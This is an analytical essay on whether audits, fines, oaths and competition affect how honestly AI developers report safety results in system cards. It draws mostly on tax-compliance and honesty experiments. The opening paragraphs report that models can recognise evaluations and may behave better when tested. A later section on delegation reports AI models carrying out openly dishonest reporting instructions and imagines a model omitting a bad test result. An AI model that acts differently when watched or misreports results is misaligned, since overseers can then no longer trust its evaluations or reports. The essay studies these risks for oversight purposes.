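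Auditors have the least evidence about whether a model behaves in use as it does in tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models of the time could tell records of tests from records of real use far better than chance, though less well than a group of human judges. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

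Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software and knew what it did, but an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests. Its system card could then be wrong without being dishonest. Fines and whistleblowers can't correct an error that nobody at the company knows about. The best an auditor can do at present is follow the example of the West Virginia researchers and compare test results with samples of what the model does for real users. Customers' privacy limits how much of that use an auditor may see, and a sample can easily miss rare behaviour.

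A yearly reading of the records therefore covers only part of the problem. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says companies should have to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also set minimum standards. The recommendations are not yet law, but if the legislature agrees to them, outsiders could examine experimental models such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and a developer would find it harder to schedule a release around an audit.

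Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a voluntary plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. An evaluator who works inside the company all year might notice a cancelled test that an auditor who visits once a year would probably miss. But evaluators who share an office with the staff they check may come to adopt the staff's views, and the company can end the arrangement because it is voluntary.

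### Models that the laws do not cover

An audit cannot detect a misleading report on a model it does not cover. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below the state laws' threshold of 10^26 training operations. Kaplan adds that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

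The laws may still cover the company itself. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a developer counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a system card for a model below the threshold is voluntary. The law's ban on misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models, although its ban on misleading statements about how the company manages such risks is broader.

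Suppose a developer releases five equally capable models in a year and only one exceeds the threshold. If the audit has a 40% chance of exposing a misleading card for that model and no chance of exposing one for the other four, it has an 8% chance of exposing a misleading card for a model picked at random. An auditor might notice a problem with one of the other cards while examining the company's procedures, but it would have no duty to look for one.

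Tax research shows how companies can respond to such a threshold. Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors companies with more than €6 million in yearly revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that far more companies reported revenue just under €6 million than the overall distribution of company sizes would predict, and concluded that these companies were avoiding the closer monitoring. The effect was stronger in industries whose sales leave a better paper trail, presumably because companies have more to fear from monitoring when the unit has records to compare.

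The Spanish result does not explain why Anthropic's models were below 10^26 operations. Computing power is expensive, so developers already have a reason to use less of it, and Kaplan's account of better algorithms would be enough to explain the figures. Spain also has thousands of companies near its threshold, so an unusual cluster stands out. With perhaps ten large developers and a few models each, nobody could distinguish avoidance from ordinary progress by counting models, though the gap in coverage is the same in either case.

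Legislators widened the gap while amending SB 53. The California Assembly's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) lists several amendments meant to answer opponents' concerns. The amendments excluded models below the computing threshold, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the California Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

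The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate models below that figure. The AI Office may therefore still be able to request information about a model that the American audits don't cover.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which models the laws cover. A company's revenue appears in audited accounts, but usually only the developer, and perhaps its cloud provider, knows how much computing power went into a model. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator relying on those estimates would have assumed that the law covered models it did not. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether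 people other than the developer can verify them. A threshold based on how well a model performs would keep up better as algorithms improve, and outsiders could test it on released models, but a developer could avoid the rules by testing its model in ways that don't show its full ability. Requiring developers to report the training computation of every major model, including those below the threshold, would at least let an auditor check the figure against the computing bills.

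## Do results from small stakes and individuals carry over to firms?

In many of the experiments behind the predictions so far, one person, usually a student, decided alone and could gain a few euros. Many people work on a system card, and a bad result in it can delay a product that earns millions of dollars a day. Economists disagree about how well laboratory results apply to decisions of that kind.

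### The dispute over laboratory experiments

The best-known sceptics are Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* They argue that behaviour in the laboratory depends on moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who volunteers to take part, and the size of the stakes. In their model, a person chooses the action a with the highest total of

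M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

where W is the satisfaction from the money the action brings and M is its moral cost or benefit. The stakes are v, the strength of the social norm against the action is n, and s measures how closely other people are watching. Participants know that the experimenters record their choices, so s is high. The model therefore predicts that people behave better in a laboratory than they would unobserved.

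The model's prediction about stakes is less definite. A larger reward gives money more weight in the decision, but it can also make the wrongdoing worse, since people forgive shoplifting more readily than embezzling millions. Levitt and List expect money to matter more as stakes rise, though not in every case.

Their most striking evidence comes from List's 2006 experiment with sports-card dealers. Small flaws affect a card's value, and an untrained buyer can't see them. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to the same kind of dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, paying more brought little extra quality unless the buyer could have the card professionally graded and might come back. AI developers also know far more about their product than their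 readers do. The results are a reason to expect less honesty from developers than from laboratory participants, but also to expect that outside verification will help.

Scrutiny affects generosity in the laboratory. When students in one experiment could share $10 with a stranger, 46% gave at least $3, but only 16% did so when the experimenters could not tell who had given what. Experiments with private dice rolls and draws suggest that honesty depends less on being watched than on whether anyone could trace a lie. The staff of an AI company may therefore care less about how many people read a system card than about whether anyone can inspect the test records.

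The economist Colin Camerer wrote the main reply to the sceptics, published in its final form in 2015. Camerer argued that experimenters can change most features of a laboratory to match a particular setting, and that there is no evidence that experiments designed this way fail to generalise. Camerer also reanalysed the card data, focusing on the trades that were most alike in the laboratory and at the show, and found only weak evidence of a difference. But this analysis left out most of the observations, including trades in which the dealers had the least reason to worry about their reputation.

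Sometimes the task matters more than the setting. Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012) found that recreational fishermen cooperated when they played a standard game with money but not when cooperating meant catching fewer fish. In most experiments on honesty, participants report a single number. People who write a system card do it as part of their ordinary work and make hundreds of small judgements, so an experiment might not produce the same behaviour even if it replicated their incentives perfectly.

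### Direction and size

Much of the dispute is about the size of effects rather than their direction. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) point out in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that most experiments test the direction of an effect, and that both sides largely agree that directions carry over. Levitt and List themselves think qualitative findings are likely to generalise even when magnitudes do not.

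Suppose that raising the audit probability from 10% to 30% makes an extra 12 students in 100 report honestly. To predict the same 12-point increase for AI developers, we would have to assume that nothing about a person or company changes the effect of an audit. To apply the result to a rise from 50% to 100%, we would also have to assume that each percentage point of audit probability increases honest reporting by the same amount. Neither assumption is plausible. To predict that more frequent audits would make developers report more honestly, we need only assume that the effect stays positive as audits become more frequent and that nothing about a developer reverses it.

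An effect can reverse from one group to another, as it did when the Minnesota warning letter had the opposite effect on high earners from the one it had on other taxpayers. So for each laboratory finding, we have to look for features of companies that could reverse it.

Results from tax experiments on individuals seem to carry over fairly well to behaviour outside the laboratory. *On the External Validity of Laboratory Tax Compliance Experiments* (Alm, Bloomquist and McKee, 2015) found that people in the laboratory followed the same patterns of behaviour as people making similar decisions outside it. Students complied less than university staff but responded similarly to changes in enforcement.

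List (2026), one of the original sceptics, now defends laboratory experiments too. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, so a gap between their results does not mean that either is wrong. Researchers can control the conditions in a laboratory and build the situation a theory describes, while a field experiment on people who don't know they are being studied shows what happens in one real market. List warns policymakers against treating the two as interchangeable. However, there are too few large AI developers for a useful field experiment on them, so regulators will have to rely on evidence from other settings.

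### Students and real taxpayers

Researchers can test one difference directly by giving students and experienced taxpayers the same task. *Do students behave like real taxpayers in the lab?* (Choo, Fonseca and Myles, 2016) reports a tax evasion game run in Britain with 200 students, 200 employees whose employers deduct their tax, and 120 self-employed people who file their own returns. Participants earned income by moving sliders on a screen and reported it in each of 15 rounds. The table shows the average share of income they reported. The lower fine equaled the unpaid tax, on top of repayment, and the higher fine was twice as large.

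| Version of the game | Students | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of an audit, lower fine | 61% | 84% | 93% |
| 40% chance of an audit, lower fine | 64% | 80% | 93% |
| Unknown chance of an audit, lower fine | 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 20% chance of an audit, higher fine | 79% | 81% | Not tested |
| 40% chance of an audit, higher fine | 84% | 89% | Not tested |
| 20% chance of an audit, lower fine, no mention of tax | 30% | 51% | 44% |

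Students were the least honest and responded the most to the fine. Doubling the fine clearly raised their compliance but had little effect on employees. Doubling the odds of an audit made no clear difference to any group except employees who faced the higher fine. Students reported more when they didn't know the odds, but that difference could be due to chance.

If developers resemble experienced taxpayers more than students, the usual experiments understate how honest developers are and overstate how much fines affect them. This may be because people bring the norms of their ordinary lives into the laboratory, as Choo and colleagues conclude. When the instructions no longer mentioned taxes, audits or fines (last row of the table), compliance fell by about half among students and the self-employed, and by well over a third among employees. The pooled data from 70 papers showed no such effect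 of tax wording, so the size of this drop is doubtful.

The results for the self-employed are another reason not to take these figures literally. Danish taxpayers hid roughly 40% of the income that only they reported, yet self-employed people in Britain reported 93% of their income in the game. The two countries differ, and honest people may be more willing to join a study. But participants may also have behaved as they thought a taxpayer should, even though a market research company handled the payments and the researchers never learned their names. The groups also differed in age, averaging 19, 37 and 49, and the students came to a laboratory while most of the others took part online.

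An executive questioned by a researcher about system cards might describe an ideal company rather than their own. Surveys and simulations with AI staff would therefore be poor evidence of how honestly their companies report. They might still show which rules staff find confusing.

Professionals generally come no closer than students to the calculating behavior that economic theory predicts. Kessler and Vesterlund cite Guillaume Fréchette's review of 13 studies that gave both groups the same standard games. Professionals came closer to the theory in only one study. In Costa Rica, chief executives were considerably more trusting and trustworthy than students. Levitt and List offer three explanations: executives may really be more trusting, they may care more about looking good to a researcher, or the sums may be too small to tempt them. Only the first would give us much confidence that a chief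 executive would be trustworthy with a billion-dollar launch at stake.

There is better evidence that a person who cheats in the laboratory also cheats outside it. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018) gave passengers on French public transport tasks in which they could lie for money. Fare-dodgers tended to be less honest in the tasks than other passengers. Those who had just been fined were more honest than the other fare-dodgers, which fits the evidence that a penalty can affect behaviour for a while.

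We can use a correlation of this kind to predict who is more likely to cheat, but not how much cheating to expect. Levitt and List describe an experiment in which students could give money to university charities. Those who gave more in the laboratory also tended to give more outside it, but students who had never donated before still gave 60% of their laboratory money. A personality test for honesty might identify the less honest employees at an AI company, but we would learn almost nothing from it about the honesty of the company's system cards.

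### Larger rewards for lying

In the 90 experiments that Abeler and colleagues pooled, raising the reward for a lie to as much as $50 had almost no effect on how much people lied. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) suspected that participants feared exposure even when nobody could see the die, so they designed a "mind game". Participants privately thought of a number, rolled the die and reported whether the two matched, so nobody could prove that they had lied. Larger rewards increased lying in this game but not in the ordinary version.

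Reporting a false score resembles lying about a die roll, because the developer's test logs contain the true score. Dismissing a bad result as an outlier is closer to the mind game, because only the staff know whether they believed it was one. The experiment therefore suggests that as launches become more valuable, staff will make more convenient judgements, while the number of false scores will change less. If staff had to write down in advance what would count as an outlier, an auditor could check those judgements.

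People are sometimes more honest when more money is at stake. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other institutions in 40 countries, and recorded whether the employee who took the wallet contacted its owner. Employees contacted the owner for 40% of wallets without money and 51% of those containing about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the rate rose to 72%. Cohn and colleagues attribute this partly to people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves, which grows with the amount.

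Other evidence points the opposite way. Alm and Malézieux report that in the pooled tax experiments, participants with a higher income in euros were more likely to evade. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which people could share money with a stranger. When the total rose from $10 to $100, the typical share given fell from 40% to 20%. Someone who keeps a lost wallet harms an owner whose name is on a card inside it, whereas the possible victims of an undisclosed weapons risk are unknown and the harm may never happen, so staff may not feel that they are taking anything from anyone.

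None of these experiments involves sums close to those at stake for a developer. A gain of $96 million, the smaller of the two amounts in the earlier calculations on fines, is almost two million times the largest reward in the dice experiments. But most of that money goes to the company. An engineer who owns 0.001% of the shares gains $960 if the company's value rises by $96 million, while a founder with 5% gains $4.8 million. The engineer's gain is not so far from the range that researchers have studied, but the founder's is well outside it, so the laboratory evidence on honesty is more relevant to those who run the tests than to those who decide on the launch.

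### Groups talk themselves into lying

People at an AI developer rarely decide alone what a system card will contain. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018) compared individuals with small groups in a version of the die-roll task where participants watched a die on video. The researchers knew the true number, so they could identify every lie. About 60% of people lied when they decided alone, compared with almost 90% of those who could first chat with their group.

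The shift toward lying was about as large when each member earned money only from their own report, so it did not depend on loyalty to the others. The chat logs contained more arguments for lying than for honesty, and members afterwards believed the norm of honesty was weaker than they had thought. This seems to contradict the finding of Abeler and colleagues that people's estimates of how many others lie hardly affect their own reports. Perhaps hearing a colleague justify lying influences people more than a statistic about strangers does.

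When a company's staff meet to discuss three weapons tests, one of which had a bad result, everyone there can hear reasons for calling that test unsound. Some of those reasons may be correct, which makes the others easier to accept. However, the laboratory groups were strangers who all gained from lying and would probably never meet again. A company can include people whose job is to object, and anyone at the meeting might later talk to a regulator. The company could also ask each tester to record a judgement of the result before the meeting, so that an auditor could see whether the discussion changed it.

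### Lawyers, boards and divided responsibility

In a company, the person with a motive to mislead may never work on the report. Suppose an engineer runs the tests, a scientist summarises them, a lawyer edits the summary and an executive approves it, and each passes on 80% of the bad news that reaches them. The published report then contains about 41% of the bad news (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though each person removed only a fifth of what they received, without lying.

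The same arrangement makes a plain falsehood harder to publish. If each of the four has an independent 30% chance of refusing to pass on a score they know to be false, the score is published only 24% of the time. These figures are invented, and in practice the executive may not know that a score is false. But the example suggests that dividing responsibility reduces outright lies and increases omissions, which is also what the evidence on norms predicts.

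Lawyers probably have the same effect, since a false statement exposes the company to a penalty and a vague one seldom does. They also learn how an authority enforces its rules, and one law firm can advise several developers.

DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) used tax records to follow American corporations after audits. The corporations became gradually more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years, and then sharply less so. This fits a company that expects no new audit for a while and becomes cautious as the next one approaches. In Denmark, by contrast, individuals declared more income in the year after an audit.

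The corporate evidence has two weaknesses. The tax authority chose which companies to audit, so the audited ones may have been changing anyway, and aggressive tax planning can be legal. Still, the evidence is a reason to doubt that a developer will become more honest just because it was recently audited. Illinois's yearly audits leave no unaudited years to exploit. But the European AI Office sends its requests on no fixed schedule, and a developer that has just answered one may reasonably expect some time before the next.

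A randomised experiment with American firms gives stronger evidence that enforcement can work on companies. Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2020) studied more than 12,000 firms that appeared to be falling behind on the taxes they withhold from employees' pay. The tax authority sent letters to some firms, sent officers to visit others and did not contact the rest. Visits increased payments substantially, and letters had a much smaller effect. In their review of tax experiments, Antinyan and Asatryan also found messages more effective when someone delivered them in person.

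The visits also changed how much tax other firms paid. Other clients of the same tax preparers paid slightly more, presumably because the preparers passed on the news, while subsidiaries of the visited firms paid slightly less. Frontier developers are likely to share a small number of law firms and auditors, so word of a serious investigation should reach all of them quickly. But the drop among subsidiaries suggests that a company may improve what the authority is examining and do less elsewhere. After an inspection, an AI developer might document its weapons tests more carefully and put less work into its tests for loss of control.

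The authority could see most of what the firms in this experiment owed, so the experiment did not test whether visits make companies reveal hidden facts. The Gujarat experiment on auditors remains the closest evidence on that question because it used independent measurements at real industrial plants, though most of those plants were simpler organisations than an AI company.

### Leaving the report to an AI model

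A developer can also delegate part of the work to its own models, such as running safety tests or drafting the system card. Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied how delegation affects honesty in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In some of them, people earned money according to the die rolls they reported, and could either report the rolls themselves or have a machine do it.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell when they delegated the reporting to a machine, and the size of the fall depended on how they gave their instructions. It was smallest when they had to write explicit rules, because cheating then meant spelling out the lie. Fewer than one in six remained honest when they only had to choose a goal on a scale between accuracy and profit, which let them favour profit without saying what the machine should falsify.

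Köbis and colleagues also found that AI models carried out openly dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. General reminders about ethics had little effect on the models, and an explicit ban on misreporting in that task worked best. The models tested are well out of date, so current ones may refuse more often. The finding about the people who give the instructions does not depend on the model, as long as it follows them.

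A manager at a developer could do the equivalent of setting the dial by telling a model to "summarise the weapons tests clearly and keep the launch on schedule". If the model leaves out a bad result, the manager can truthfully say that nobody ordered the omission, and no employee has to feel dishonest.

Delegating to a model, however, leaves better evidence than a spoken conversation. If developers kept the records and the auditor had a right to see them, the auditor could read the model's instructions and earlier drafts, then run the same instructions again to see what the model leaves out. Companies could also forbid open-ended instructions for safety reports and require the model to list every test run with its score.

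### Why published effects shrink

Even when an effect keeps its direction, the published figure is often too large. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared academic studies of nudges, such as reminders and redesigned letters, with trials by government nudge units, which recorded all their results. Antinyan and Asatryan report that the average effect in the government trials was 1.4 percentage points, about one-sixth of the average in the academic studies. Selective publication explains much of the gap.

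Selective publication can inflate results even when every team reports truthfully. Suppose a letter raises compliance by 2 percentage points, and many teams test it in trials so small that a typical result is off by about 2 points in either direction. A result then has to reach about 4 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant increases, they publish about one trial in six, and the average published effect is 5 points, two and a half times the true effect.

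Antinyan and Asatryan found signs of selective reporting in the tax experiments they pooled. Researchers seemed more likely to report results that were statistically significant or went in the expected direction. If this inflated the effects of threats and moral messages by similar amounts, the comparison between them may be more reliable than the size of either effect.

Experimental design, like selection, is a source of error. List describes a study by Huber and colleagues (2023) in which thousands of people took part in different experiments testing whether competition makes people behave less morally. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. According to later work that List cites, allowing for differences in design, analysis and participants roughly doubles the uncertainty around a result. If an experiment finds that an oath raises honesty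 by 10 points, with a margin of error of 4, a regulator should treat the margin as about 8 even before asking whether executives resemble the participants.

Effects can also fade, and most laboratory sessions last only about an hour. Gneezy and List (2006) gave some workers in a real job an unexpectedly high wage, and those workers worked harder for the first few hours but not over the following days. An executive who signs an honesty oath every year may similarly come to treat it as routine paperwork.

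Not every finding should be divided by six. The comparison concerns nudges, whereas audits and fines change both what people must do and what they can gain. The pooled laboratory data also come from many papers, so a single lucky result is less likely to distort them. Surprising results from small studies, such as the fine that doubled lateness at six day-care centres, deserve the largest discount.

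### What is likely to carry over

The table sorts the main findings by how well they should carry over to companies the size of frontier developers. "Size uncertain" means the effect will probably go in the same direction but may be much larger or smaller.

| Finding from experiments | In firms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A higher detection probability makes full compliance more likely | Direction should hold | A company loses from exposure as a person does, provided that the audit can find the fault |
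| People report accurately what an outsider also knows | Direction should hold | A lie is easy to expose, whatever the size of the company or its motives |
| Auditors report more truthfully when the audited company does not choose or pay them and someone checks their work | Direction should hold | The best evidence already comes from firms |
| Heavier fines make full compliance more likely | Size uncertain | Students respond more than experienced taxpayers, and a fixed fine may be tiny beside a company's gain |
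| Many people are honest when nobody can check | Size uncertain | Stakes are larger and groups find excuses, but a false score has to pass through several hands |
| Honesty oaths and warning letters increase compliance | Size uncertain, probably smaller | Selective publication inflates the effects of letters, and the effects of oaths may fade |
| The threat of a close examination makes people report more | May reverse | Companies with advisers may hold back information in order to negotiate, as wealthy taxpayers in Minnesota may have done |
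| Taxpayers report more in the year after an audit | May reverse | American corporations became more aggressive for a few years |
| Larger rewards do not increase lying | May reverse | Rewards did increase lies that left no trace, and executives can gain far more than any participant |
| Groups lie more than individuals | May reverse for plain falsehoods, but not for omissions | Any member can refuse to sign a false score or report it, while each can soften the wording a little |

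## Does competition between developers outweigh enforcement?

In most experiments on audits and fines, one participant's report did not affect what the others earned. AI developers, however, compete with each other. If one postpones a launch because its model failed a weapons test, another can release first and win customers who may not come back. Competition therefore increases what a developer gains from a misleading system card, so deterring one requires a higher probability of detection.

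In the earlier calculations on fines, a European fine of $1.5 billion deterred a developer from seeking a gain of $96 million once the detection probability exceeded 6.4%. This break-even probability would rise to 19% if a close race tripled the gain, and to 32% if it quintupled the gain. An authority that detects a quarter of misleading cards would still deter the developer if the gain tripled, but not if it quintupled.

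In this formula, competition matters only because it raises the reward for cheating. People in a race may also react to their rivals in ways the formula leaves out.

### A race with no auditor

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people recruited online play the part of two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. They also earned a small amount in every round:

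| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development thus earned a player more in each round, whatever the rival did. But it could also lead to a setback at the end, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

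The best plan against a rival who always chose safe was to be very slightly less safe, because the prize was so much larger than the round payments that a tiny lead was worth a considerable risk. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose unsafe just once, that player would win by half a step. Even in the 90% group, the chance of a setback would be only 10%, so the player's average payoff would be about 99 units. Choosing unsafe in every round against the same rival would bring an average of only about 12 units.

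Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and neither was confirmed. They expected players to choose unsafe less often in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but the rate was about 56% in both. They also expected the rate to depend on players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task, but found no clear relation.

Players in the 10% group, which was added later, chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. The lower risk may not fully explain the difference from the 60% group. About 69% of players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

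In a post hoc analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later. The link with the rival's last choice was about half as strong once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between pairs, so some pairs may have been more reckless throughout.

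The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose safe in a round, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

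The game had no audits or fines, and the players had nothing to report. The setback was more like an accident that ruins the company responsible and harms nobody else. The experiment is therefore evidence about pressure from a rival, but it doesn't show whether fines work less well under that pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future versions could add monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown. AI models would be poor substitutes for people in such tests. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Are More Diverse* that models could recite the rules of this game while losing track of the race, and that rewording the game changed their choices.

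If companies copy each other as people did in the experiments, a developer that sees a rival launch a model without publishing its weapons tests will be more likely to do the same. Rivals would not copy a shortcut they didn't know about.

### Cheating to keep customers

In another laboratory experiment, Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2010) found that competing for a reward made people who were bad at the task, and so had little chance of winning honestly, cheat significantly more. Huber and colleagues compared many experimental designs and found that competition made people behave slightly less morally on average.

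Real companies have more to lose than participants in experiments. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not attract drivers by charging less, but they could attract them by passing cars that should have failed. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

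Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each extra rival, about one in 100 of the cars that should have failed passed instead. Nearby stations had no such effect on stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by a city government or a utility. This makes competition for customers a more likely explanation than some other feature of busy neighbourhoods. New stations, which had few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones.

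New York's stations competed under regular enforcement. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one for every station. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still made stations more lenient, though the effect might have been larger without the audits.

A stricter test seems to have worked better. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets some of the indicators the test relies on. The rules allowed two unset indicators for cars from model year 2000 or earlier and only one for later cars. Extra rivals raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. This is a reason to care more about whether an audit of an AI developer can find a missing test than about how often audits take place.

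In one respect the stations resemble AI auditors more than AI developers, because the customers who paid for an inspection were also the ones affected by its result. In New York, pass rates rose with the number of nearby rivals until a station had at least five. When Illinois developers begin choosing their own auditors, having more auditors to choose from could likewise put pressure on each auditor to be lenient. The shortage of qualified AI auditors may therefore limit that pressure.

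Research on companies that make products also links competition to lower compliance. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers' actual emissions that found more cheating where competition was fiercer, measured by market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose. *Does market power encourage audit compliance?* found that companies in more competitive industries complied less with accounting rules and bought lower-quality audits, even though a company with many rivals might want a thorough audit to reassure investors.

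Customers can sometimes make honesty the better competitive strategy. In a laboratory market run by Fatas, Morales and Sonntag (2020), a compulsory rating showed which firms avoided tax. Participants playing consumers boycotted those firms, even at a cost to themselves, and the firms began to pay more tax. When firms could choose whether to disclose the rating, this improvement disappeared in large markets. Rivals can also help with enforcement, because a company that obeys the rules loses business to one that does not. Bennett and colleagues suggest that compliant companies could monitor their competitors. An AI developer has the staff to test a rival's released model and a reason to publicise any result that contradicts the rival's system card.

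### Making companies compete to avoid an audit

Regulators can also build competition into audits. In an audit tournament, the company whose report looks worst beside its rivals' reports is the most likely to face an audit. *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) develops two such rules. In its experiments, participants reported more honestly under both rules than under random audits.

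*Regulatory performance of audit tournaments and compliance observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2016) reports a later experiment that shows where the extra honesty comes from. According to the 2014 version of the study, 120 students played in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds. In each round, students chose how much to produce, up to 40 units, and paid a charge for every unit they reported. The computer then inspected two of the five and fined them for any units they had not reported. In half of the groups, it chose the two at random. In the others, it estimated each student's output, with an error of up to 17 units in either direction, and inspected the two students with the largest gaps between the estimate and the report.

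Let t be the charge for reporting a unit, p the audit probability, u the number of hidden units and F(u) the fine for hiding them. F′(u) is how much the fine rises with one more hidden unit. Under random audits, a student who cares only about money hides units up to the point where

t = p × F′(u).

Under the tournament, reporting another unit also makes an audit less likely. If all five students behave alike, it lowers the chance by 1/34, or about 3 percentage points, because the errors in the estimate cover a range of 34 units. The student therefore stops hiding units sooner, where

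t = p × F′(u) + F(u)/34.

For example, if a student would pay a $10 fine for what they are hiding now, reporting one more unit saves an extra 29 cents on average. With the values in the experiment, the theory predicts students will hide 21 units under random audits and about 9 under the tournament.

The students were more honest than that. They hid about 15 units on average under random audits and a little over 4 under the tournament, although the number of inspections and the fines were the same. As the students gained experience, the share who hid everything they could under random audits rose from less than 9% in the first five rounds to more than 35% in the last five, while reporting under the tournament stayed fairly stable. Showing students photographs of one another beside their choices made no clear difference under either rule.

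Students told smaller lies in the tournament, but no more of them were fully honest. Between 70% and 90% hid something under both rules. A developer in a tournament might therefore publish a bad result on a weapons test but add a generous explanation of why it doesn't matter. Readers would still be better off than if the developer had left the result out, because they could judge the explanation themselves.

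Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2021), in *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation*, tested an audit tournament in groups of three, with one audit per round. Each participant chose how much of a harmful activity to carry out and how much of it to report. The less a participant reported compared with the other two, the more likely they were to be audited.

| Audit rule | Did participants know the others' true activity? | Average activity | Average report | Share reported |
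|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 90 | 25 | 28% |
| Random | Yes | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| Tournament | No | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Tournament | Yes | 84 | 56 | 66% |

The tournament more than doubled the share that participants reported, whether or not they knew what the others had done. But participants in both experiments competed only to avoid an audit, whereas AI developers would also compete for customers. Bayer's *The double dividend of relative auditing* combines both kinds of competition, with firms in the same market whose chance of a tax audit depends on one another's tax returns. In the laboratory, these firms evaded less tax and produced more, so competition in the market did not cancel the effect of the audits.

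### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and blamed competition. According to Gallagher, Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept building. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

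Karnofsky's account is the closest thing to direct evidence that rivalry makes honest safety assessments harder. It also suggests that a strict promise can discourage honest reporting. If a score above the limit forces a pause that no competitor has to make, staff have a strong reason to call the score an outlier. Without the promise, they can report the bad score and still release the model. Dropping the promise may therefore have made Anthropic's reports more reliable but its conduct less predictable.

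Gallagher concludes, more harshly, that companies that write their own safety rules and judge their own performance will weaken the rules whenever competition makes them expensive. In this view, Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not accept the lost profits. The prediction came true, but that doesn't prove rivals were the reason. The policy was voluntary and carried no fine, so deterrence theory would also predict that a company would drop it once it became expensive. A company could also cite competition as its reason when it had other motives.

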